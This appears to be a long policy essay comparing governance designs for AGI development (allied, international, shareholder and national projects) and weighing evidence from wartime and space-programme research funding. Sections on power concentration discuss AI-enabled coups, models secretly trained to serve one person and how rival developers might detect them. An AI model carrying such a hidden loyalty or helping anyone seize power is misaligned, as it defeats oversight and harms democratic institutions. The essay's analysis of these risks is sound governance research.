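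| Property | What Belfield means by it | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves and spies can't take the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | The developer releases nothing until rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that leads developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
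| Peaceful | Little risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those who run the AI are unlikely to turn it against people's rights or against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy because several elected governments would back it, but those governments would not vote on its decisions. He thinks voting would risk gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so Washington would probably decide after informing or consulting its allies, who could object or leave.

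The companies would profit from the models, and the United States would get the earliest access and the largest benefits. People in the other member countries could use the models through a central service, or through licensed organisations that ran their own copies. Belfield would exclude adversaries because of the risk of espionage. He discusses poorer countries only in a footnote, where he gives the moral argument that everyone should share the benefits because everyone bears some of the risk. He also suggests a possible trade. Countries can claim a share of the benefits from their genetic resources under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the text and images that AI companies train on may be a similar resource. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give anyone.

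Allies could hold the United States to its promises through the chip supply chain. Belfield points out that a Dutch company, ASML, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate the steps between designing a chip and installing it in a data centre. The allies could take that business to a rival project, though he doubts that those in East Asia would risk it while they depend on the United States for defence. This leverage would also shrink over time. The data centres would be on American soil, under American guard, so an ally that left after the decisive training run would lose access to the weights unless it already had a licensed copy.

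### MacAskill's coalition with fixed votes

MacAskill sets out a more formal arrangement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites and gave countries votes based on how much they invested in the system and used it. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, but not India, the world's largest democracy. He chose the nine because they already share intelligence or are essential to making chips.

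The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train the most advanced models without permission or attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Members would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies and individuals could not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

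MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards in addition to a signed agreement. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them until six founders agreed. He admits that the United States might refuse the shared switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

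However, his draft treaty leaves out the switches, the divided weights and the rule about six founders. Without that last rule, the two-thirds requirement might not restrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It could then make every major decision alone, unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%.

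MacAskill and Hadshar do want fixed votes, for a different reason. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and a system of one person, one vote would give it control. They also want the arrangement to be temporary, because people will understand the problem better later and will have AI to help them. The draft treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then, though, the United States might need the others' chips much less, and so have less reason to offer them good terms.

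### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers *open global investment* to a state project. In his model, ordinary companies build AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. One company could lead, or several could compete. Today's situation is already fairly close to this, since foreigners can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta.

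Shareholders would vote, but Bostrom imagines shares carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, with those carrying more votes perhaps reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Investors would receive the profits, and governments would tax them. People too poor to invest would get little unless a charity, a pension fund or their own government bought shares for them.

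Bostrom argues that ownership through shares would still be fairer than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. A US project in which every American had an equal stake, and nobody else had any, would have one of about 0.96. The calculation is right, but a Nigerian farmer without savings would own nothing in either case. Compared with the US project, share ownership would mainly give rich foreigners a stake and leave poor Americans without one.

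His main protection for investors is property law, which is older and better tested than any new AI treaty. Influential Americans who owned shares would also have a reason to oppose a seizure. The company could build data centres abroad, and foreign governments could hold digital keys that its American data centres needed to keep running. But owning shares doesn't give anyone the right to use the product. The US government could still restrict sales of the best models, as its export controls briefly did in June 2026, leaving shareholders in Lagos unable to use a system they partly owned.

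### What India or Nigeria would get

India and Nigeria are populous democracies with far less compute than the United States, so they are a good test of what these plans offer outsiders.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, each country would receive whatever peaceful benefits Washington chose to share. If Washington stopped sharing them, the obvious response would be to leave. Members of the NPT can withdraw on three months' notice, and nuclear history suggests that leaving can be a real threat. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada with heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. India could keep and use what it had been given. Access to an AI model over the internet would give a country nothing comparable, because the supplier could switch it off.

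Belfield promises neither country anything yet. India might be able to bargain its way in with its engineers, but Nigeria would find this harder.

MacAskill's plan is specific enough to calculate. He would distribute half of the 10% equally among countries in good standing and half according to population. About 185 countries and 7.4 billion people are outside the founding group. India has about 1.45 billion people, so if every country qualified, its share would be:

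5% ÷ 185 + 5% × (1.45 ÷ 7.4) ≈ 0.03% + 0.98% ≈ 1.0%

The same sum gives Nigeria, with about 235 million people, 0.19%. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, the money would divide like this:

| | Share | Yearly payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | $1,530 |
| Other eight founders | 15% | $150 billion | $360 |
| India | 1.0% | $10 billion | $7 |
| Nigeria | 0.19% | $1.9 billion | $8 |

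The founders would pay for their shares, while India and Nigeria would get theirs free, along with cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. To get a seat on the board, a country would have to provide more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a seat in a project of that size would cost over $10 billion. India could afford this, but for Nigeria it would be around 4% of annual economic output.

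If the members broke their promise, neither country could do much about it. Under MacAskill's proposal, the members themselves would decide who is in good standing and how to enforce the project's agreements, with no court or outside arbitrator. India could start training its own advanced models, but the members would control most of the chips it needed and could cut it off from all trade in AI.

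Under Bostrom's model, each country would own the shares it paid for. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, 1% of the company would cost India $14 billion, and 0.19% would cost Nigeria about $2.7 billion. If the US government then seized the company, both countries could sue for compensation in American courts, which is a better remedy than the other plans offer. A government could combine the two ideas by giving poor countries ordinary shares. Bostrom suggests something similar, that ideally a fund under United Nations control might hold some of the stock.

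### Speed, China and votes that follow money

A project with many governments could be slow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries influence over only a few major decisions and letting the United States make the rest. This would help, but the more freely the United States can act, the less the project does for people who have no vote there. Those major decisions also include when to release each model, which could come up every few weeks if AI were advancing very fast. Bostrom's proposal could avoid most of this delay because its companies already exist and need no treaty, while Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

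China is a harder problem. Belfield would exclude it but later invite inspections and share some test results, to reassure Beijing that the partnership was not preparing an attack. Bostrom would let Chinese investors buy shares, though he expects that China might still run its own project. MacAskill would welcome China as an ordinary member, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier. But his formula would give China a free share of about 1%, similar to India's. China could buy more, but that is still a poor offer for a country whose best models are only months behind the American ones.

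In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give China a much larger role. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans dangerous research, while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. China has to be a leader because the plan would fail if either country refused to take part. They aim to delay superintelligence until it is safe to build, so they don't have to settle who would own it.

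Allocating votes by investment gives rich countries the most power. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that if every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, and that the United States would never agree to this. They add that moving from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while including the whole world multiplies it by only about ten more. This comparison is a bad reason to deny more than seven billion people a vote, though it may be a fair way to estimate how many moral views a government takes into account. A compromise is possible, since Intelsat had a second body in which every country had one vote, but MacAskill's plan doesn't include one.

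In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the best that the United States would accept. He also worries that an international project could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it, because he now thinks it more likely that using AIs to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people want.

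If MacAskill is right about that, regulated companies look better and the case for a shared project becomes much weaker. If progress is explosive, he and Hadshar expect the government to take over a private AGI project anyway, in a hurry and without other countries. MacAskill is therefore more confident that someone should work out the details of a shared project in advance than that governments should create one.

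## Would a single project concentrate too much power?

Aschenbrenner wants the leading American laboratories to merge, and MacAskill's shared project would also leave its members with one main developer. Either way, a small group would run the most capable AI in the world with no rival close behind. Supporters think a single project is easier to guard and command. The main worry is that its leaders could use the AI to seize or keep power, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop them.

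### What rivals do for everyone else

Rose Hadshar, MacAskill's co-author on world government, and Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. It compares merging all Western AGI development into one project with keeping several, and describes three ways the merger would concentrate power.

A single project would concentrate power most directly by eliminating competitors. The merged project would have their chips and staff, and nobody would watch it the way they had watched one another. A rival developer has engineers who can tell when a model is behaving strangely, and a commercial reason to tell the public. After a merger, few outsiders would have that expertise. The project would also no longer need to win customers by showing that its AI served them and not its makers.

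The public would probably have weaker AI too. Companies sell their best systems partly because their rivals do, while a project without rivals could keep its best system for itself. Hadshar and Davidson treat this as a loss of power as well as convenience, because they are considering future systems that would let people do far more than they can now. A newspaper or an opposition party could check the project's claims if its AI were nearly as good as the project's, but with much older AI it might have to trust them.

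Finally, the developer and the government would grow closer. The government will probably work with any company near AGI, but the president has limited time. Five developers would have to share that time, while the director of a single project could become one of the president's closest advisers. The project would gain access to the government's money, land and intelligence, and each side would find it harder to refuse the other.

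Hadshar and Davidson think these changes would make a coup easier. One route is a *secret loyalty*, in which somebody trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. If the army and police then adopted the model, that person would secretly have power over both. Rival developers are among the few people who might detect the loyalty.

A merger would add little to the concentration of power if one company was going to pull far ahead anyway. Hadshar and Davidson also consider a well-designed single project that let many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could end that arrangement whenever they liked, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing plan for making such a project obey its own rules once it was enormously powerful.

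### A tentative verdict

Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good.

The most obvious benefit of a single project is that Western developers would stop racing each other and could spend more time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this gain is smaller than it looks. Regulators could slow the race without a merger, and teams inside one project can race too. Competition can also help safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

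A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and give the United States more room to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more quickly than the United States did. And if politicians had founded the American project to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when a pause was most useful.

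The other possible benefit is security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. A very large project could also have more weak points, such as staff and buildings, than several small ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to protect the model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has great resources and would have the strongest motive to steal them.

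Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. The government might be unable to protect several companies at once, regulation might fail to calm the race between them, or China might lack the chips to keep up. Their conclusion also depends on how they weigh the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in exchange for a calmer race. Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled this trade-off.

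Aschenbrenner would answer that a merger is coming anyway. Hadshar and Davidson doubt it. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if total revenue is more than double the cost of training an AGI, two developers can each pay for their own. Competition law works against monopolies, and the government can be deeply involved through contracts with several firms. They worry more that AI will speed up AI research so much that one developer leaves the rest behind. They think governments could prevent this, but if governments didn't try, the country could end up with a single dominant project that nobody had voted for.

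They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than whether there is one project or several. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from their verdict. For example, a merged project that answered to Congress could well be safer than five unaccountable companies.

### Coups have always needed people

Davidson and Hadshar returned to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden. Their institutional argument starts from the fact that nobody can take over or run a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs and are loyal to one person, that person no longer needs their consent.

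Refusals to cooperate have often decided whether an attempt to seize power succeeds. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into the city, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

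Soldiers can stop a leader from using the army against civilians only if many of them refuse, because a leader can replace one general but not most of an army. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and sent the troops in anyway, and he went to prison.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligence belongs under the government's chain of command, because he relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders. As he says, the US military could already seize power, but a great many of its about 1.3 million active-duty members would have to be willing to take part.

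His point that automation would let a chief executive stage a coup without the staff applies to governments too. Aschenbrenner expects AI agents to be "in charge of our economy and military" before long, and he wants the United States to replace its whole arsenal within years. If AI directs a fleet of drones, a general's refusal to join a coup matters only if it stops the drones. Under his plan, the project's researchers would also be constantly monitored and less free to leave. That would help against spies but make it harder for anyone to warn the public.

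The same holds for a government once AI does enough of the work of its armed forces and officials. A president would have one advantage over a chief executive, who would plainly be committing a crime by sending drones to the Capitol. A president already commands the armed forces and could present each step as a lawful response to an emergency, as Yoon tried to do.

Aschenbrenner can reply that the government still has better safeguards than AI companies. He complains that the companies barely control their own staff, so an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. Congress, the courts and elections would be independent of a government project and its director. Armies also change slowly (the B-52 bomber entered service in 1955 and still flies), so soldiers may keep their jobs long after programmers lose theirs.

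The reply about speed is good, but it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's forecast that the current arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The outside institutions also depend on people. In a note, he praises the government's monopoly on "the biggest guns" because it lets citizens settle their disputes in court. But when a court rules against a president, officials and marshals have to enforce the ruling, and soldiers may have to choose whom to obey. Aschenbrenner's trust in old institutions is reasonable while people run them. By his own forecast, it will stay reasonable for only a few more years, unless the law keeps people in those jobs or the AI refuses illegal orders.

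### An advantage at home as well as abroad

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call for such an AI but doubt that a country in a race could build one. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumption behind the race that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They argue that racing would then be self-defeating. A rival that saw the system coming would have a reason to attack before the system was finished. If its makers lost control of it, they would face something stronger than any army. If they kept control, they could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones.

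People who want to race usually say they are protecting liberal democracy from a Chinese superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman share that aim, but point out that an American superintelligence could end democracy too. Democracy's survival would depend on the goodwill and competence of whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether they worked for one company, led a government project or belonged to part of the national security establishment.

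Katzke and Futerman consider, as a remedy, an AI system that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier would. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers would have to decide what those principles require in thousands of situations. A race would leave little time for this, and its secrecy would keep the public out of the decision. Katzke and Futerman also suspect that no limits would be strong enough to constrain a superintelligence, in which case citizens could hope for an enlightened despot at best.

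The claim that power over other countries would become power at home needs more support. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but President Truman could not threaten to use them on Americans. They gave him no hold over voters, who gave Republicans control of both chambers of Congress in 1946. A superintelligence would be more useful at home if it could target particular people or institutions, for example by spying on one candidate or disabling one police force. A system that can do almost any mental work could probably do this, but that is a further assumption.

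Still, supporters of a race who think superintelligence could defeat China's armed forces have to explain who in the United States could restrain the people in charge of it. If they answer that American institutions could easily do so, they should be less afraid of what it could do in Chinese hands. Geography and surprise might partly explain why superintelligence would threaten a foreign military more than institutions at home, but probably not fully.

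A company with a decisive advantage would be just as dangerous as a state with one, so none of this is a reason to prefer private companies. Katzke and Futerman want neither to have that advantage, and propose that the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence and check each other's compliance. They think each country would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same.

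### More projects, more chances

Having several private projects is also dangerous. Each additional project means another chief executive who might be tempted to abuse their power, and more chances for an employee to steal the weights or a training run to go wrong. If several companies had systems more powerful than the police and the army, the government might be unable to enforce the law against them. Political scientists often follow Max Weber in defining a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. A government that could not make an AI company obey the law would have lost part of that monopoly.

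Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that centralising AI development "may also be crucial" to preserving this monopoly and the government's control of society. The suggestion is one sentence in a catalogue of about 400 research questions, and they don't develop it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They consider a US national project too dangerous to pursue and want governments to prepare for an international halt.

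Barnett and Scher's risk ratings suggest that a national project would protect people better against criminals than private companies would, but less well against the project's own leaders. They rate the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse AI as low under a national project but high if private companies continue with little regulation. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium with private companies, and give the same ratings to the risk that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent authoritarian regime. They think the risk of losing control of the AI is high in both cases. These ratings are their own judgements, which they don't support with numbers.

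The state could also keep its monopoly on force without monopolizing AI development. Several companies build weapons for the US government, which decides who may own and use them. But, as Aschenbrenner says, a company that has trained a superintelligence already has a working weapon. A shipyard that builds a submarine doesn't have a crew ready to use it against the government, whereas a superintelligence might not need people to operate it.

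### One project or four

A simple sum shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of producing an attempted takeover. Each rival independently has a probability *d* of exposing the attempt and stopping it, and any attempt that no rival stops succeeds. A single project has no rivals, so the risk is 5%. Four projects give four chances of an attempt, but each attempt has to get past three rivals:

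4 × 5% × (1 − *d*)³

If *d* is 50%, the risk is 20% × 0.125, or 2.5%, which is half the risk from one project. If *d* is 20%, it is 20% × 0.512, or about 10%, which is double. The two arrangements are equally risky when *d* is about 37%. (The sum slightly overstates the risk from several projects because it counts a world with two successful attempts twice.)

The same method works for other numbers of projects:

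| Projects | Risk if *d* is 20% | Risk if *d* is 50% | Value of *d* at which the risk equals that of one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | n/a |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 3.8% | 42% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 23% |

Two is the hardest number of projects to defend, because the second project doubles the number of possible plotters, while each has only the other watching it. If *d* is 20%, a country would need thirteen projects to bring the risk below that of a single project. The 5% is invented, but it doesn't affect the last column as long as every project is equally likely to produce an attempt. The comparison then depends only on the number of rivals and how good they are at catching each other.

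Nobody knows how good rival AI developers would be at catching one another's wrongdoing. Developers can examine one another's models if the owners agree, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025, and both published their results. But rivals can also miss a fraud for years. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. Other carmakers had the laboratories and the motive to expose it, but a university team in West Virginia measured the excess pollution and published the results in 2014. Carmakers can at least buy a competitor's car and test it, whereas a model that a company used only internally would be much harder to examine.

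The calculation also assumes that each rival's chance of catching an attempt is independent of the others'. Developers that rely on the same tests will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where all three rivals catch an attempt or all three miss it, three rivals are no more likely to catch it than one, and *d* has to reach 75% before four projects are as safe as one.

Giving every project the same 5% is another simplification. A merged project would have more resources and closer ties to the president, which might make an attempt more tempting and more likely to succeed. But companies in a hurry might be careless about whom they trusted with their models.

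The calculation also leaves out courts, inspectors and Congress. If they stopped half of the attempts everywhere, every risk would halve and the comparison would stay the same. But a government may be better at policing companies than at policing itself. If these outside bodies stopped half of the attempts in private companies and none in a state project, four companies would be about as safe as one state project even if *d* were only 20%.

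Having several projects increases the risk of accidents and theft, because each additional developer creates another chance for a model to escape or a spy to copy the weights, and a rival can rarely help in time. Exposing a takeover attempt also may not be enough to stop it. A company that found a secret loyalty in a competitor's model could tell the newspapers, but someone with legal authority would still have to act. If the plotter were the president, many of the people with that authority would work for him.

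### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Private companies might also protect democracy by refusing government demands. The best test so far came in 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree.

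Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, or to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage military systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. He refused to drop the restrictions.

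When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth applied the label, but the government did not invoke the Act. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, though in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Neither decision settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

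The refusal shows that a private company can resist the state and survive. Anthropic had many other customers, and it could sue in its own name. The director of a national project would have neither advantage. A president could probably dismiss a director who refused, and the public might never learn what the disagreement was about.

Anthropic refused, but within hours of the deadline OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses, though it had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic rejected.

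Having several companies therefore helps more with exposing a plot than with refusing an improper demand. One alert rival may be enough to reveal a plot, but the government can still get the tool it wants unless every capable supplier refuses. If four companies each had a 70% chance of refusing an improper demand, and they decided independently, the chance that all four refused would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A single company would have a 70% chance of refusing, but a single project run by the president's appointees would probably have a much lower one.

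Supporters of state command can draw a different lesson from the dispute. The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a technology, and that a contractor should not have a veto. A company executive who can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help defend an ally. Aschenbrenner objects to this unilateral power, which is unaccountable even when the executive uses it well.

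The problem with that position is that the law may allow a lot. US agencies have bought Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Congress could forbid this, which would be more democratic than relying on a company's contract, but until it does, a company's refusal is one of the few obstacles.

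The threat to use the Defense Production Act may be the most important part of the dispute. The Act clearly allows priority orders, but it is much less clear whether it lets the government make a company remove restrictions from a model. If courts allowed that, the government could compel each company in turn, and the state would have about as much power with ten developers as with one.

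## Do open or closed programmes spread the gains more widely?

Supporters of an Apollo-style programme and of open-weight models both assume that sharing a technology spreads its benefits. Economists have tested parts of this assumption by studying American military research in the 1940s, the space race, the sequencing of the human genome, and a 1956 order that opened up the telephone monopoly's patents. The political argument began during the Second World War, when a senator and an engineer disagreed about who should gain from taxpayer-funded research.

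### Bush against Kilgore

Before the Second World War, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at MIT, persuaded President Roosevelt to pay universities and companies for military research. Bush soon ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Its contractors developed radar, mass-produced penicillin and did the early work on the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat (2023) calculate in *America, Jump-Started* that at the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

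Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, thought the system served the public badly. Much of the money went to big companies and a handful of universities, and many contracts let them keep the patents, so taxpayers could pay twice for the same invention. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would choose its projects to solve social and economic problems. Bush replied in 1945 with *Science, The Endless Frontier*, a report to the president. He also wanted a single agency, but one run by scientists and focused on basic research.

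Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, after five years of debate.

| Question | Kilgore | Bush | The 1950 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns patents from public money? | The public | Usually the contractor, with a free licence for the government | Left to each contract, which had to protect both the public interest and the contractor |
| Where should the money go? | To many regions and kinds of institution | To the best scientists and institutions | The foundation had to avoid "undue concentration", but no region got a fixed share |
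| Who controls the agency? | People who answer to elected politicians | Scientists | A director and a board, all appointed by the president |

Bush got most of what he wanted, except that President Truman insisted on choosing the director. The foundation concentrated on basic research and scientists administered it, but it was small. While the two sides argued, the navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts, and each had its own rules. Federal research money stayed concentrated in a few places. Congress didn't set a general patent rule until 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small companies keep patents on inventions they made with federal money.

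The delay may be the most useful lesson for a national AGI project. The congressional commission's proposal also leaves open who would own the results. If companies and agencies signed contracts before the rules were set, they would decide much of the ownership themselves, as they did in the 1940s.

### What public money did for the places that got it

Kilgore feared that the places with the wartime contracts would stay ahead after the war. Gross and Sampat tested this with records of every OSRD contract and the patents that came out of it. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, then compared clusters with large shares to those with small shares over the period from 1930 to 1970.

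Until 1940 these clusters followed the same trend. By 1960, a cluster where OSRD had funded 10% of the patents was typically about 20% further above its pre-war level than one where it had funded 5%, and by 1970 about 30% further. Middlesex, where MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar, was an extreme case. OSRD funded nearly half of the county's wartime communications patents, and by 1965 the county was producing more than ten times as many of them as before the war.

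The gains spread within these clusters. New firms moved in or started up, and the largest patent holder's share fell, so former company towns came to have many inventors. But the gap between these clusters and other places widened. Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore "was right to be concerned", though they can't say whether spreading the money more evenly would have produced less useful research in wartime.

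They also can't say how much of the local growth was new. When an engineer moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two states grew even if the country gained nothing. To look for a national effect, they compared the United States with Britain and France. After the war, patenting in the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily grew over 50% more in the US than in those two countries. They adjusted for general differences between the countries, so Europe's post-war poverty alone shouldn't explain the result.

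In 1940 British scientists gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, which made compact, powerful radar possible, and much of the industry that followed grew up in the United States. An ally that joins a shared AGI project could likewise get access to the AGI but miss out on most of the businesses built around it.

OSRD is a poor test of openness, because it combined wartime secrecy with private patents. Much of the knowledge came out soon after the war, however. The Radiation Laboratory published 28 volumes on its work, and its scientists were free to take jobs elsewhere. A programme can evidently begin in secret and still lead to broad growth, at least if the secrecy ends early. (Atomic research, which stayed secret for much longer, is a different story.)

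Evidence from the space race is less favourable to public funding. NASA chose its contractors partly because they were already good, so their later growth might have happened without NASA. To get around this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports to list the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents for the counties and industries that had worked on similar technologies before Sputnik. This method captures the demand for space technology without relying on NASA's own choices, according to Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer.

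In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that output and employment in those counties' space industries grew about 35% to 50% relative to others. But the firms didn't become more productive, and neither other industries in the same counties nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s.

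At 30 cents of output per dollar, Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year would add about $30 billion to output. The programme would have to justify most of its cost by what it built, and Whalley thinks governments should judge such missions that way. The 30-cent figure is uncertain, though. Gross and Sampat cite an earlier draft of the study as evidence of a large effect, and Kantor and Whalley (2023) still called the effects "meaningful". The published article calls them "only modest". The study also covers only manufacturing, so it would miss most of what farmers gained from satellite weather forecasts.

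Apollo cost well over $200 billion in today's money, more than twenty times as much as OSRD. Kantor argues that its effects were modest because it "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. OSRD greatly advanced several fields. The two studies also measure different things, patents and factory productivity, and a county can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive. Still, if Kantor is right, an AGI project that mostly bought more chips for known methods would probably do less for other industries than one that paid for new kinds of research.

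Apollo also shows that a politically open programme doesn't guarantee wide economic gains, because the growth that Kantor and Whalley could measure was limited to the industries that did the work.

### What it costs to keep results closed

The sequencing of the human genome is a better test of openness because a public and a private team did it at nearly the same time. Governments and charities in several countries paid for the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and cost about $3 billion. In 1996 its laboratories agreed to put new DNA sequences online within a day, for anyone to use. Celera, an American company founded in 1998, sold access to its data and restricted what customers could do with it.

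Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and could charge for access to them for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and released them. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with ones that had been public from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research into the genes' effects and the development of diagnostic tests by 20% to 30%.

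The gap persisted after the restrictions ended. A likely reason is that early work on a gene attracts more work. Once one laboratory has linked a gene to a disease, others can copy its methods and check its result, but they have no such starting point for a gene that nobody studied in those two years.

The reduction may have occurred because Celera's genes were less interesting. Williams kept finding it when she ran the comparison in several ways, which makes this explanation less likely but can't fully exclude it. Her study compares Celera's restrictions with a world in which the same genes had always been free, so it doesn't measure what the public gained from the race. After Celera appeared, the public project brought forward its deadline, so people may have got the whole genome sooner because a private company wanted to sell it.

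By contrast, Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found that gene patents had no effect on follow-on research. The difference may be that a patent holder has to publish the invention, whereas Celera controlled access to the data itself. If so, a national AGI project's terms of access could matter more than who formally owned its inventions.

The Bell System gives the clearest evidence on what happens when a government opens up a private company's technology. Bell ran most of the American telephone network, made over 90% of the equipment, and owned Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to break it up. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup because it relied on Bell Labs for military research, and in 1956 Bell and the Justice Department settled. Bell stayed whole but had to license all its existing patents for free, and it could not enter any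 business outside telecommunications.

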